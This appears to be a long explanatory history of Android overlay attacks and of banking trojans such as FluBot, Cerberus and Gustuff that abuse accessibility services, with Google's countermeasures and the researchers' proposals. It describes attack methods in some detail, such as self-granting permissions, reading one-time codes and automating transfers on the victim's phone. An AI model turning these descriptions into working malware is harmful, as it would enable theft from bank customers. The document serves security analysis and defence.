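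CommonsWare, writing while Android 8 was still in preview, thought this was a minor improvement. An attacker could let the victim reach Settings and then cover the switches there with a floating window. The notification was more useful, but people who had chat heads open all day might learn to ignore it. The first preview still granted the permission automatically. Android 8 also broke CommonsWare's own small tool, which warned whenever a newly installed app requested the overlay permission. Because of new limits on background activity, the tool had to keep checking for new apps, which used more battery.

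Developers can also protect their own apps from overlays. Since Android 2.3, they have been able to make a button ignore touches that passed through an overlay. Guardsquare's *Obscure touch detection* says Android 10 added a flag for touches that land on an uncovered spot while an overlay covers something nearby. This flag would reveal an overlay with a hole in it, like the one in Cloak and Dagger. But Android Developers warns that Android has no default protection against partial covering. Developers have to write the check for each case, and the check can interfere with harmless apps.

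Neither check helps against a fake login screen, since the real app never receives the touch. Android 12 (2021) added a better defence against this attack by letting developers hide other apps' overlays while a particular screen is showing, with one line of code. Guardsquare (2023) recommends this for every screen where people enter a PIN, a password or card details. Fratantonio and colleagues proposed something similar in 2017, but their proposal would also have restricted accessibility services.

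The messaging app Briar adopted the new call, and its developers tested it by running Red Moon on top of their app (described in Briar's *API 31 tapjacking protection*). They also kept the old check as a precaution. A banking app that never adds the call gets no protection from it. An attacker can also skip the overlay and show the fake login page as an ordinary full-screen page of the malicious app, which Android treats like any other switch between apps.

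### Android 12's opacity rule

Android 12 also introduced a defence that doesn't depend on developers. The system discards touches that pass through another app's window in a way it classes as unsafe. This is on by default for all apps, according to Android Developers' *Compatibility framework changes (Android 12)*.

A copy of Google's guidance on the developer forum SegmentFault lists as exempt the windows that Android trusts, such as those of keyboards, the Google Assistant and accessibility services, and windows that are invisible or completely transparent. Ordinary overlays are allowed if the user can see through them well enough. Rufino, in *Cap alpha to max if SAW + FLAG_NOT_TOUCHABLE*, gives the limit as a combined opacity of 0.8 at the point of touch, on a scale from 0 (fully transparent) to 1 (fully opaque).

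The opacities of stacked windows don't simply add up. A window with opacity *a* lets through a share 1 − *a* of what is behind it, and a second window lets through a share of what is left. For windows with opacities *a*₁ to *a*ₙ, the combined opacity is

1 − (1 − *a*₁)(1 − *a*₂) … (1 − *a*ₙ)

Two half-transparent windows have a combined opacity of 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, which is under the limit, so Android lets the touch through. A third window raises it to 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875, and Android blocks the touch. Without this calculation, an attacker could build a solid cover out of many faint layers. Comments in e Foundation's copy of the code indicate that Android applies the limit to each app's user ID separately, so in principle two cooperating apps could each stay at 0.75 and together hide about 94% of what is underneath.

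The rule caused problems for legitimate apps. A screen dimmer with an opacity of 0.9 covers the whole screen and lets every touch through, as a deceptive overlay does, so its users could see their phone but not operate it. Google had expected some of this and contacted developers during testing. After the release, a phone maker reported that the problem was more widespread, and Rufino changed Android to lower the opacity of such overlays to the permitted maximum. The dimmers worked again, though they could no longer make the screen quite as dark.

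The rule is a strong defence against an overlay that hides the real page and lets touches through to it, because the attacker must either let the victim see the page or lose the touch. It doesn't stop a fake login screen, which receives the touches itself. It also doesn't apply when the victim taps a hole between overlays, because that touch doesn't pass through any window. And since Android trusts the windows of accessibility services, a malicious app that already has accessibility access can cover anything.

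### TapTrap

By 2025 Android had a fairly complete set of defences against windows drawn on top of other apps. *TapTrap* (Beer, Squarcina and colleagues, 2025) got past them by putting the decoy underneath the other app.

Any app can open a screen that belongs to another app and choose the animation, such as a slow fade. In TapTrap, the malicious app picks an animation that leaves the new screen transparent, so the victim still sees the old screen while the new one receives every touch. TU Wien Informatics describes the researchers' demonstration, a game in which the player collects points by tapping bugs. The game opens a browser that the player can't see and places the next bug where the browser has a button, so tapping the bug presses the button.

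The malicious app needs no permission for this. The defences against touches on a covered screen don't apply, because nothing covers the screen that the attacker wants the victim to touch. The researchers could use the attack to bypass permission dialogs and even wipe the phone, and it worked on Android 15.

They then examined 99,705 apps from the Play Store and found that an attacker could use 76.3% of them as the hidden target. None of the apps was found to be carrying out the attack at the time, though the survey can't rule out malware spread outside the Play Store. In a user study, all 20 participants missed at least one version of the attack. This result is weaker than the one in Cloak and Dagger because some participants may have caught other versions. Philipp Beer, the first author, advised users to watch for the icons that Android shows when an app uses the camera or microphone. According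 to TU Wien, people who want to be safe can turn off animations in the accessibility settings.

The browsers and GrapheneOS, a version of Android built for security, fixed the problem first. Beer and colleagues note alongside their code that Firefox fixed it in version 136. Google's fix for Android seems to have come in December 2025. Android Open Source Project's *Android Security Bulletin* (2025) lists two serious flaws in the code that handles transitions between screens in Android 13 to 16. One could lead people to grant permissions unknowingly, according to MITRE's *CVE-2025-48639* (2025), an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. The other allowed tapjacking because of what OSV's *ASB-A-266433089* (2025) calls an "insecure default".

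Neither entry mentions TapTrap, and the Android Open Source Project credits the two reports to other people, one of them a researcher at ByteDance. Google hasn't confirmed that the patches stop TapTrap, but they very probably do, because the description and the affected code match it closely. A phone has the patches if its security patch level is December 1, 2025 or later. Phones whose makers stopped sending updates before then don't have them.

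Researchers kept finding new ways to do the same thing. In June 2026 Google disclosed a flaw in the code for hiding windows, which attackers could use to trick users into approving permissions (OpenCVE, *CVE-2026-0048*, 2026). In September it disclosed another, which let an attacker bypass the user's consent and affected versions up to Android 17 (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-28631*, 2026). Beer and Riccardo Lamarca were credited with a third, also published in September, in the activation screen for device administrators (Lutra Security, *CVE-2026-28656*, 2026), which Lockerpin had covered eleven years earlier.

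## 2016 to 2021: how banking trojans used accessibility services

A thief can steal a password with a fake login screen, but the bank may still ask for a one-time code or notice a login from an unfamiliar phone. Between 2016 and 2021, banking trojans began using accessibility services to get past both checks, by reading the code off the screen and later by making the transfer on the victim's own phone. By the end of 2021, most active banking trojans abused accessibility services, according to *When your phone gets sick* (2021), a study by the German security company SRLabs.

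### From a text message to the switch

SRLabs analysed a sample of FluBot, a trojan that had been spreading since late 2020. In July 2021, people in Germany received a FluBot text message that announced two new voicemails and included a link. Other FluBot messages said that a parcel was about to be returned to its sender. *Flubot* (Segura and Govers, 2022), a history of the trojan, attributes the success of the parcel messages to online shopping, since many recipients were used to getting such texts. Some messages contained misspellings or random letters, which helped them get past the phone companies' spam filters.

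The link led to a website that imitated a company such as T-Mobile or DHL and offered an app for hearing the voicemail or tracking the parcel. Android shows several warnings when someone installs an app from a file obtained outside an app store, which is known as sideloading, but people who wanted to hear their voicemail clicked through them. One version of the website showed visitors a message that their phone was infected with FluBot and offered an app to remove it.

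Each infected phone then helped to infect others. FluBot uploaded the victim's contacts to the criminals' server and received phone numbers and messages to send. It also blocked the numbers it texted, so that recipients couldn't easily contact the sender about the messages. The texts affected several million phone users around the world, according to fedpol's *Cybercrime* (2022), a statement by the Swiss federal police and prosecutors. Far fewer phones seem to have been infected. Segura and Govers write of thousands of devices. Dutch police disabled FluBot's servers in May 2022 as part of an operation by eleven countries. They said they had disconnected ten thousand victims and prevented 6.5 million texts (Such TV quotes their statement). The police had still not identified the people behind FluBot when they announced this.

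Criminals also spread malware through Google Play, so avoiding links in text messages didn't protect everyone. They uploaded droppers, apps that look harmless but install the malware. *The Rage of Android Banking Trojans* (2021), by the Dutch security company ThreatFabric, describes one group that kept getting droppers disguised as QR code scanners back into the store for 13 months. The droppers infected at least 30,000 devices, even though ThreatFabric was reporting them to Google throughout.

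However it reached the phone, the new app soon asked for accessibility access. If the victim refused, many trojans asked again. *SharkBot* (2021), a report by Cleafy, the Italian company that discovered the trojan of that name, describes fake pop-ups that kept appearing until the victim accepted. TeaBot, which Cleafy had discovered earlier that year, drew its pop-ups on top of all other apps.

The developer also chooses the name under which an accessibility service appears in Settings, so a trojan's service can have a name that hides what it does. ESET (2018) found a trojan that posed as a battery optimizer and called its service "Enable statistics". Cerberus, a trojan that criminals could rent from June 2019, used the name "Flash Player Service", according to Security Affairs.

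### How one grant produced the others

Once the victim had turned on its accessibility service, the trojan could grant itself other permissions. If it requested permission to read text messages, for example, the service could click "Allow" before the victim had time to read Android's dialog, much as a screen reader clicks a button for a blind user. If a capability depended on a switch in Settings, the service could open the right page and turn the switch on.

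An early example was a version of the trojan Svpeng that Kaspersky found in July 2017. *A new era in mobile banking Trojans*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, reports that once Svpeng had accessibility access, it made itself a device administrator, gave itself the overlay permission, became the default app for text messages and approved its own requests to make calls and read contacts. The victim didn't have to touch the screen again. This worked even on fully updated phones because it didn't rely on a bug. Kaspersky saw only a small number of attacks in the week it watched, but they were spread over 23 countries.

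Later trojans collected a similar set of powers. The table combines what Securelist, SRLabs, Cleafy and ThreatFabric's *Cerberus* (2019) found.

| Further power | Use to the thief | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access to text messages, or the role of default messaging app | Reading one-time codes, hiding messages, infecting contacts | Svpeng, FluBot, SharkBot |
| Drawing over other apps | Fake login pages | Svpeng |
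| Device administrator status | Making removal harder | Svpeng |
| Exemption from battery saving | Staying active and connected to the criminals' server | FluBot, SharkBot |
| Turning off Play Protect | Avoiding Google's malware scanner | Cerberus, FluBot |

Permission dialogs protect people only if a person answers the app's request. A trojan with an accessibility service requested permissions and then approved them itself. It could also navigate Settings, so the extra steps that Google had put in front of special permissions didn't slow it down.

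Some trojans used the accessibility service in place of other permissions. BrazKing, which IBM analyzed in 2021, requested only a few permissions, none of which Android classes as dangerous. It used the accessibility service to read the screen, record typing and press buttons in the bank's app. Requesting so little also made BrazKing look less harmful to anyone who checked its permissions.

### Taking the password and the code

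Accessibility events made it easy to show a fake login page at the right moment, because each event includes the name of the app it came from. Cerberus compared that name with a list of targets and, if it found a match, showed the fake page made for that app. The list that ThreatFabric found in August 2019 had 30 apps, 15 of them for banking (seven French, seven American and one Japanese). The rest were mostly email, messaging and social apps.

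FluBot first sent its server a list of the apps on the phone. The server returned the fake pages it had for those apps, so the trojan didn't need to carry hundreds of pages for banks the victim had never used.

If the fake page didn't work, FluBot could record what the victim typed into the bank's real app. It received an accessibility event each time the text in a field changed and sent the new text to the criminals. SRLabs considers this method more dangerous because the victim sees only the real app working normally. TeaBot recorded typing only in the apps it targeted, which produced less internet traffic than recording everything.

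Svpeng also took a screenshot each time the victim pressed a key. Some banking apps block screenshots, so for those it went back to fake login pages. The trojan could switch methods when a bank blocked one because the same accessibility grant supported them all.

The thief also needed the one-time code. SharkBot could read incoming text messages and hide them from the victim, and it listened for the accessibility event that Android sends when a notification appears. FluBot also asked for notification access. In January 2022 its developers made it reply to notifications with messages from the server, apparently to infect more people, but they removed the function in the next version.

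Some people get their codes from an app such as Google Authenticator, which generates them on the phone, rather than by text message. Intercepting their texts doesn't reveal these codes, but the codes still appear on the screen. ThreatFabric's *2020 - Year of the RAT* (2020) reports that the developers of Cerberus added a function in January 2020 that read them there. TeaBot could even open Google Authenticator on its own.

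The code is no longer a separate check when the victim banks on the same phone that receives or generates it and a trojan can read everything on that phone.

### Staying on the phone

Android 7.1 had made it easier to uninstall device administrators, but an accessibility service doesn't need to be one to protect itself. When the victim opened FluBot's page in Settings, FluBot immediately went back to the previous screen, before the victim could press "Uninstall". ESET found that some trojans aimed at Brazilian bank customers pressed "Back" repeatedly whenever the victim opened certain antivirus apps or the screen showed words that suggested an uninstallation.

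Garda's *GNCCB* (2022), a statement by the Irish police, told people to suspect any app that showed an error message when they tried to uninstall it, and to reset the phone to its factory settings. ESET suggested uninstalling the trojans it had found in 2018 from Safe Mode, where they couldn't run and press "Back".

Cerberus, SharkBot and TeaBot all hid their icons after installation, so many victims had no reason to try removing them. Cerberus also hid from researchers, whose test phones usually lie on a desk or are simulated. It counted steps with the phone's motion sensor and stayed inactive until the phone had moved enough.

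### Trojans for rent

Most of the criminals who used these trojans hadn't written them. In December 2016 someone calling himself maza-in published an article that explained how to build an Android banking trojan and included the code. The trojan could show fake login pages and intercept text messages. Others used the code to make a group of trojans known as BankBot. maza-in told *Forbes* that he wanted to expose Google's mistakes, but he was also privately developing a better version, Anubis, which he rented out from late 2017.

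Anubis combined fake login pages with keylogging, sound recording and a live view of the screen. Its keylogger worked in every app on the phone, according to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques. *Anubis II* (Paganini, 2019), which reproduces an analysis by ThreatFabric, reports that each customer chose which apps to target and that a typical copy of Anubis targeted about 370.

Someone leaked Anubis's code in January 2019, and two months later the administrator of a criminal forum said that the police had arrested maza-in. Former customers kept using Anubis anyway, and the QR code scanners on Google Play were still installing a modified version in 2021. Criminals could then rent Cerberus instead, for $2,000 a month or up to $12,000 a year. After its code leaked too, ThreatFabric counted the two leaks among the main reasons for the growth of banking trojans. The accessibility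 switch worked reliably enough for criminals to build a business on it and reuse the same code for years.

### From stealing passwords to operating the phone

A thief with a password and a code typically logged in to the victim's account from another device. Banks responded with fingerprinting, which identifies a device by its characteristics, and device binding, which ties an account to a particular phone. Criminals tried to imitate the victim's phone by copying its characteristics and sending their traffic through it. According to ThreatFabric, banks learned to detect this too, so criminals began to use the victim's actual phone.

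The gang behind the Retefe trojan controlled Android devices remotely as early as 2016, using TeamViewer, a legitimate remote support program. The gang had experience with Windows malware, where remote control was common. It remained rare in Android malware for several years, partly because it required an accessibility service.

Cerberus adopted the method in January 2020. It started TeamViewer on the victim's phone and used the accessibility service to type in the login details and approve the connection. A criminal could then use any app as the owner would. The new version also stole the victim's PIN or pattern by showing a fake lock screen. ThreatFabric concluded that the criminals wanted to unlock the phone while the victim wasn't using it.

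Using a program like TeamViewer makes the attack easier to detect, and TeaBot didn't need one. According to Cleafy's *TeaBot* (2021), the trojan sent the criminals a continuous series of screenshots, and its accessibility service carried out their taps and swipes. In January 2021 it targeted only Spanish banks. By May it had added banks in Germany, Italy, Belgium and the Netherlands, and targeted more than 60 in total.

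Live control requires a person to carry out every theft, but a trojan that ESET found in November 2018 automated the theft. It showed a notification urging the victim to open PayPal, waited for the victim to log in, and then clicked through a payment to the attacker. In ESET's test it tried to send 1,000 euros, and the process took about five seconds. The trojan didn't steal the password, and two-factor login didn't stop it because the victim entered the code as usual. The theft failed only if the account had too little money and no card attached, and the trojan tried again each time the victim opened PayPal.

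Gustuff did something similar across many more apps. Group-IB, a security company that found the trojan on criminal forums in April 2018, reports that it could target more than 100 banking apps and 32 cryptocurrency apps, and that criminals could rent it for $800 a month. It filled in payment forms automatically, with a separate script for each bank. In the script ThreatFabric reproduces for an Australian bank, Gustuff logged in with the stolen PIN or password and paused between steps so that the session would look more natural. It could then go to the payment screen and send money to a mule, a person whose account receives stolen funds. One of the four Gustuff networks active in 2021 collected 757 sets of login details in a week, though ThreatFabric doesn't say how many led to a theft.

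Medusa could alter payments that the victim was already making. It could replace the text in whatever field the victim was filling in, including the recipient's account number, so that the victim approved a real payment to the wrong person. PixStealer, which criminals distributed through Google Play in Brazil, was tiny and didn't contact a server. Check Point Research found that its only function was to transfer all the victim's money out of one bank's app, which left antivirus software with little to detect.

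SharkBot, which Cleafy found in October 2021, combined most of these techniques. It stole login details with a fake page and recorded the account balance and the bank's security checks. Then, on a command from its server, it filled in and sent a transfer. Cleafy found 22 targets, including banks in Britain and Italy and five cryptocurrency services. Some of SharkBot's functions were unfinished, and parts of it had names containing "test" and "example", so Cleafy's report shows what the trojan was built to do rather than how much it had stolen.

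### Why the bank saw a familiar device

On-device fraud is theft carried out by operating the victim's own phone. Cleafy's *TeaBot is now spreading across the globe* (2022) uses the term for taking over an account directly from the compromised phone. This defeats checks that recognise a customer's device, because they identify only the phone making the payment, and the bank infers that the customer is using it.

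A bank can require customers to register a new device, which gives it a chance to notice when a thief logs in from one. The trojan avoids this check by making the transfer from the customer's phone, through the bank's own app. If the bank sends a code to confirm the transfer, the code arrives on the same phone, where the trojan can read it and type it in.

To counter Gustuff, Group-IB recommended that banks use device fingerprinting to detect when someone uses a stolen password on an unknown device. This can help against Gustuff's fake login pages, but not against the transfers it makes from the victim's phone. Group-IB also recommended analysing how customers behave, which is more likely to detect those transfers.

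Cleafy's claim that automated transfers also get past behavioural checks, because the trusted user appears to be doing everything, is probably too strong. A script that fills in a form in a few seconds doesn't behave much like a person typing on a small keyboard, and the pauses in Gustuff's script suggest that criminals worried about this. A bank can also check the payment itself, for example whether a customer is suddenly sending most of their balance to someone new. Cleafy and ThreatFabric both sell fraud detection to banks, so they have some interest in describing the banks' existing checks as inadequate.

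Some apps tried to detect the accessibility service directly. When Coinbase's Android app detected a service interacting with it in a way that would allow keylogging, it asked the user to shake the phone to authorize the interaction. SRLabs approves of this method because a trojan can imitate taps and swipes but can't shake the phone. Few other apps had a similar check in 2021.

### One switch and a deceived user

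TeaBot requested accessibility access to observe the user's actions, read the contents of windows and perform gestures. As with any accessibility service, the victim had to accept all three powers or none, and couldn't block the service in particular apps, such as a banking app. The Hacker News' *BrazKing Android Malware* (2021) points out that once installed, trojans of this kind need the victim only to turn on the service.

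The user who turned on accessibility access also believed something false about the app, so more care wouldn't necessarily have led to a better decision. Yet the standard advice still depends on the user's judgment. MITRE ATT&CK's *Abuse Accessibility Features* lists one mitigation, telling users to be wary of suspicious links, downloaded apps and giving apps accessibility access.

SRLabs knew of no countermeasure in Android that would stop the abuse and keep accessibility features usable. It proposed making users authenticate twice and acknowledge a clear warning before turning on a newly installed service, reasoning that only a minority of people use these features. Blind users would face the same steps, and the steps might not have stopped many of FluBot's victims, who had already dismissed several warnings to hear a voicemail. SRLabs also wanted Google to scan every app that requests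 accessibility access, wherever it came from. A scan would not depend on the victim's judgment, but it would have to finish before the victim turned on the service, because FluBot could turn off Play Protect afterwards.

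## 2017 to 2021: Google Play's attempts to reserve accessibility services for assistive tools

In its own store, Google could not only scan apps but also decide which kinds could offer an accessibility service. The obvious rule would allow only software for disabled people, as Google's developer documentation already specified. But a screen reader must be able to read every app and press any button, and banking trojans exploit the same powers. Many legitimate apps also used these services for purposes unrelated to disability. Password managers filled in login forms, automation tools such as Tasker pressed buttons for their users, and a plug-in for Smart Launcher, an app that replaces the home screen, tracked unread notifications.

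### The 30-day ultimatum of 2017

In November 2017 Google emailed developers whose apps requested accessibility access. One of these emails, published by 9to5Google, gave the developer of a battery-saving app 30 days to explain to users how the app's access helped people with disabilities. A developer who couldn't do that had to remove the accessibility service or unpublish the app, or Google might remove the app from the store.

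Google seems to have been reacting to a particular attack. Android Police (2017) linked the emails to malicious apps called "Smart AppLocker", which Trend Micro had found on Google Play, one of them with more than 500,000 installations by Trend Micro's account. The apps used accessibility access to install malware and showed a fake progress bar made of toasts, short messages that could serve as overlays without permission. Google had already patched the flaw in toasts, but it couldn't patch accessibility access because that was a feature.

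The ultimatum alarmed many developers and users. *Google Reconsidering Accessibilty Crackdown for Android Apps* (Ramel, 2017) lists LastPass, Tasker and the call blocker Should I Answer among the apps at risk. Another was Universal Copy, which lets people copy text that an app doesn't let them select. It reads that text the way TalkBack does.

Some critics shared Google's worry about security. CommonsWare wrote in *AccessibilityServices, Play Store Bans, and API Design* (2017) that it completely understood the reason for a ban. A security researcher who blogs as reyammer (2017), and who had demonstrated accessibility attacks, was glad that Google was finally acting but didn't see how this would help. The blog post *Google’s Extremely Shortsighted and Bizarre New Restrictions on Accessibility Services* (2017) objected that Google hadn't defined "disabilities", which left developers guessing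 about apps that were useful to both disabled people and others. The company behind the password manager 1Password argued in a thread on its forum, *Accessibility based Autofill, question of future*, that its service met the original intent of the accessibility framework.

Within days, Google gave password managers a reprieve. It wanted them to use Autofill, an interface introduced in Android 8 for filling in logins, addresses and card details. But Li's *Google details Autofill plans in Oreo as LastPass gets reprieve* reports that only 0.3% of devices ran Android 8 at the time. LastPass later adopted Autofill but kept its accessibility service, according to 9to5Google's *LastPass adds non-beta support for Android Oreo’s Autofill API, but keeps accessibility*.

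In December Google paused the 30-day notice for everyone while it evaluated "responsible and innovative uses of accessibility services", according to an email that Android Police published. It asked developers to justify their use of the services and set interim rules. Developers whose apps used the access only to help disabled users had to state this in a fixed sentence. Other developers had to explain why their app needed to observe the user's actions and what it did with each capability it had declared. Google kept this distinction between assistive and other apps in its second attempt four years later.

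### How apps used the interface

Diao, Zhang and colleagues (2019) made the largest count of accessibility services on Google Play in *Kindness is a Risky Business*. They collected 91,605 apps in 2018, covering the most popular in every category except games. Only 337 (0.37%) had an accessibility service, but more than half of those had over a million installations.

The researchers used language-processing software to sort the services by purpose, based on the descriptions that developers write for the accessibility settings page. Reading notifications was the most common purpose, at 30.8%. Some developers still preferred an accessibility service to a notification listener because it also worked on old phones. Another 17.9% closed background apps, mostly to save battery, by pressing the "Force stop" button in Settings, because Android doesn't let ordinary apps force-stop other apps directly.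 Filling in text accounted for 5.5%.

Only 11 apps mentioned users with disabilities. Diao and colleagues counted the rest as misuse, even where the use was harmless. This strict definition depends on what developers chose to write. An app that presses buttons automatically can, as the researchers acknowledge, greatly help someone with a motor impairment, whether or not its description says so. They also concluded from Google's retreat in 2017 that what counts as "misuse" depends mostly on whether users are happy with it.

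Even so, the study found a risk in honest accessibility services. Some app stores other than Google Play used one to press "Install" for the user after a download. The researchers built a malicious app that had no accessibility access and waited for such a download to finish. It then opened Android's installer for a trojan with the same name as the app the user wanted. The store's service checked the name and pressed "Install". This worked nearly every time on a Motorola phone. At least 11 stores with tens of millions of users were vulnerable.

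The researchers recommended that Google build additional narrow interfaces, like the notification listener, for the other tasks developers were using accessibility services for. Apps that support old phones would still need accessibility services for years, though.

In *A11y and Privacy don’t have to be mutually exclusive* (2021), Huang, Backes and Bugiel tested whether assistive apps can be distinguished from malware by their code. They compared 55 malware samples, 35 popular utilities and five assistive apps, which together contained 101 accessibility services.

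| What the service requested | Malware (57 services) | Utilities (36) | Assistive apps (8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events from every app | 86% | 67% | 100% |
| Permission to read window contents | 74% | 83% | 75% |
| Both | 60% | 56% | 75% |

Eight services are too few for precise percentages, but the assistive apps clearly didn't request fewer powers than the malware did. A rule that gave each app only the powers it needed would therefore still give a screen reader more powers than many trojans use.

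Assistive apps and malware couldn't be told apart by the functions they called either. Voice control software finds a button and presses it, as does malware that silently installs other apps. They differed in what triggered an action and where the data went. A person's voice or head movement triggers a click in an assistive app, while half of the malware behaviours the researchers examined started on their own once the service was on. A screen reader sends text to the loudspeaker, while spyware sends it over the internet. However, some utilities also sent data over the internet, such as McAfee Safe Family, a parental control app that sent records of a child's web and app use to a server.

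### The rules of 2021

XDA Developers' *Google is trying to limit what apps can use an Accessibility Service* points out that by 2021 Android offered recommended alternatives for many of the features that developers had built on accessibility services. Google announced new rules that year, originally due to take effect on October 15. Google's *Use of the AccessibilityService API* gives November 3 as the start date for apps built for Android 12. This time Google said that it was not blocking non-assistive uses.

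The rules rely on a setting called isAccessibilityTool in the file that describes an accessibility service. It is false by default, and developers may set it to true only if the app's primary purpose is to support people with disabilities. Screen readers, Braille systems and software for controlling a phone with a switch or by voice qualify, and so can tools for people with cognitive impairments. Antivirus software, automation tools, assistants, monitoring apps, cleaners, password managers and launchers don't qualify. A general voice assistant doesn't qualify even if it helps some people with motor impairments.

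Apps outside this group must show a disclosure and get the user's consent before the user turns on the service. The disclosure must appear in the app during normal use and be separate from other privacy notices. It must describe what data the app gets through the accessibility service and how the app uses or shares it. The user must then agree through an action such as tapping a button. Android also shows its own warning in Settings.

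The developer also fills in a form for Google's reviewers, explaining why the app needs the interface and which personal data it collects, and submits a short video. The video must show the disclosure, what happens if the user agrees or refuses, and a core feature that uses the access. Developers of assistive tools don't have to show the disclosure, but they must also fill in a form, name the disabilities their tools are designed for and show the service in use.

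A criminal can lie in the disclosure, but Google can compare the form with the app's behaviour, and can remove the app or close the developer's account if it finds an undeclared use. Either penalty would hurt a company with millions of users far more than someone who uploads droppers under throwaway names.

XDA Developers expected the rules to reduce abuse but also to make some developers drop innovative features. Google classifies apps by their purpose and not by who depends on them, which is a problem for disabled people. A person who can't tap reliably may need an automation tool more than any app on Google's list. In 2021 the classification only meant that this person had to read another disclosure. It matters more now because Google exempts only verified tools from its ban on apps that plan and carry out actions on their own, and Advanced Protection, an optional high-security mode, denies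 accessibility access to other apps, as Android Authority reports.

Google (2022) wrote that it had "significantly reduced" unnecessary, dangerous or disallowed use of the interface in apps moving to Android 12, but gave no figure. In the same announcement, it wrote that 98% of apps moving to Android 11 or later had cut back their access to sensitive data and functions in general.

Criminals adapted to the restrictions. Security Magazine's *300,000 banking Trojan infections from Google Play in 4 months* reports ThreatFabric's observation that earlier droppers had used accessibility access to install the actual malware automatically. Because of Google's restrictions, newer droppers did less that looked suspicious, which made them harder to detect. The trojans they delivered came from outside the store, where Google Play's rules on accessibility didn't apply. According to The Hacker News (2021),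 four trojans caused more than 300,000 infections this way between August and November 2021.

### A reminder after 24 hours

Android 12 also used the new setting for apps from outside the store. If a service isn't an assistive tool, the system shows a notification titled "Check access settings" 24 hours after the user turns the service on. The notification shows the service's name and a warning that it can view and control the screen, with an option to open its settings. Declaring a trojan to be an assistive tool doesn't prevent this, because Android accepts the declaration only if the app came from a trusted store, as Mishaal Rahman explains in *Android 13's New Sideloading Restriction Makes it Harder for Malware*.

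A day is too long when a trojan can send money within seconds, as the one that targeted PayPal did. Rahman makes the same point about fast-acting malware and gives it as one reason for the stronger restrictions in Android 13. Even a victim who noticed the reminder in time might not have been able to act on it, because trojans like FluBot closed their own settings page as soon as it opened.

The notification was also easy to miss. *Prompt notifications for non-accessibility services*, Chang's code change that added it, gave it low importance and made Android remember when the user dismissed it, so that it wouldn't appear again for the same service. Users on Google Issue Tracker nevertheless complained that it kept coming back for apps they had chosen deliberately, and that they couldn't turn it off. One was a developer who got it for apps they had written. Google replied that it was working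 as intended.

### Limiting what a service receives

Huang and colleagues proposed changing the interface itself so that developers split an accessibility service into modules, each running in its own sandbox with only the access it needs. One module might follow the user's head movements through the camera, another might find the button at a given position, and a third might speak text aloud. Android passes data between the modules. The rest of the app gets only a reference to the data. It can pass that reference on, but it can read the data only if the policy for that app allows it.

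The researchers rebuilt two real apps in this way. In their version of TalkBack, one module gets the text of whatever the user touches and passes it to a module that can only produce speech. Neither module can send the text over the internet. In EVA Facial Mouse, which lets people move a pointer with their head, the camera module sends a position to the other module, which clicks there without reading the button's text.

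This would block much of what the banking trojans did. FluBot couldn't have sent a victim's typing to its server through a module that only speaks, and Gustuff's scripts couldn't have found the fields and buttons they needed in a bank's app. A malicious head-pointer app could still click at fixed positions without seeing the screen, for example if it knew the layout of a phone's home screen. Android could stop this by comparing each click with the user's actual movement, but only if the camera module came from someone trustworthy. The researchers based these claims on the design and didn't test it against their malware samples.

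Few people would notice the added delay. The time before TalkBack started to speak rose from about 11 to 19 milliseconds, and the time for a click with the facial mouse rose from about 16 to 30 milliseconds. The burden on developers was greater, because the researchers had to change more than 3,000 of TalkBack's roughly 27,000 lines of code to convert its core function alone.

Their converted version also falls well short of a full screen reader. It reads out what the user touches, but neither module is allowed to press a button, so a blind person could hear "Delete" but not delete the photo. Allowing button presses safely would require the same check against the user's gesture that the facial mouse needs. A screen reader that sends pictures to an online service for a description would need internet access restored, at least to approved addresses. The researchers left open whether any policy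 could distinguish automation tools from malware.

Someone also has to approve each app's policy. In the prototype the user does this, but Huang and colleagues concede that people have handled Android's permission prompts badly.

### Google's figures for 2022

Accessibility abuse remained a major problem after the new rules. *Security & Privacy Product Inclusion* (Kleidermacher, Arriaga and colleagues, 2024), a paper from Google, includes an internal ranking of malware methods from 2022. Observing and operating apps through an accessibility service ranked second, behind loading code while the app is running, which helps malware hide from reviewers. Reading text messages through a notification listener ranked fifth, and fake login screens ranked seventh. The paper doesn't explain how Google measured this or include a ranking from an earlier year, so it doesn't show whether the 2021 rules reduced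 the abuse.

The same paper reports a survey in which 7% of smartphone users in Germany and 9% in Japan used accessibility features, compared with 78% in Kenya and 77% in Nigeria. When SRLabs proposed extra steps before activation, it assumed that only a minority of people use such features, which looks wrong for Kenya and Nigeria. But the survey counted adjusting the text size, which was one of the most common answers and doesn't require an accessibility service. Stricter rules for services would therefore probably affect a much smaller share of people.

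Kleidermacher and colleagues worry that malware is more dangerous to people who already have accessibility services turned on, because an attacker doesn't need to persuade them to enable one. This isn't obvious, since every service has its own switch and turning on TalkBack doesn't give a trojan access. An attacker would have to hijack the service that is already running, as Diao and colleagues did with the app stores.

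## 2022 and 2023: Android 13's restricted settings and how malware got around them

Google Play's rules didn't apply to apps that people downloaded from a link, and Android 12 reminded users about an accessibility service only a day after they had turned it on. Android 13, which Google released in August 2022, introduced a block that Google calls restricted settings. If an app was installed from a standalone file, Settings greyed out its accessibility service, and the user had to lift the block before turning the service on.

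Restricted settings are based on a guess about where malware comes from. Android considers only how an app was installed, not what it does, and examining its behavior would hardly distinguish a screen reader from a trojan anyway. A store can review an app before offering it and remove it later, but possibly nobody has checked a file linked in a text message. Google tells users to be suspicious of unexpected messages about a missed delivery or a voicemail (FluBot used both stories) and of apps that insist on changing a setting. It also concedes that some legitimate apps need the blocked settings, such as an app for people with disabilities.

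### Session-based installation and the source label

An Android app comes as a file called an APK, and a browser, a store or any other app can get one installed in two main ways. Rahman describes both in an article about a 2022 test version of Android 13, though the article is now dated July 2026.

The simpler way to install an app is to hand its file to the system's own installer, which asks the user to confirm and then installs it. Browsers, mail clients and messaging apps usually do this. App stores normally use session-based installation, in which the store opens an installation session, supplies the app's files and tells Android when to finish. Stores prefer this method because it makes installation smoother for the user. Android 13 treated apps installed this way as coming from a store and didn't block their settings.

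Android's code decides whether the block applies to an app by checking a label that records where the app came from. *Add a new API to let app installer to flag package source* (Wai, 2022) let installers set this label to one of five values: a store, a file on the device, a file that the user downloaded, some other source, or unspecified. The same change made the system's installer label every loose file it receives as a "downloaded file" if the request includes a referrer, meaning the address that led to the file, and as a "local file" otherwise. Either label triggers the block. A comment in e Foundation's copy of the code calls these apps "potentially dangerous packages".

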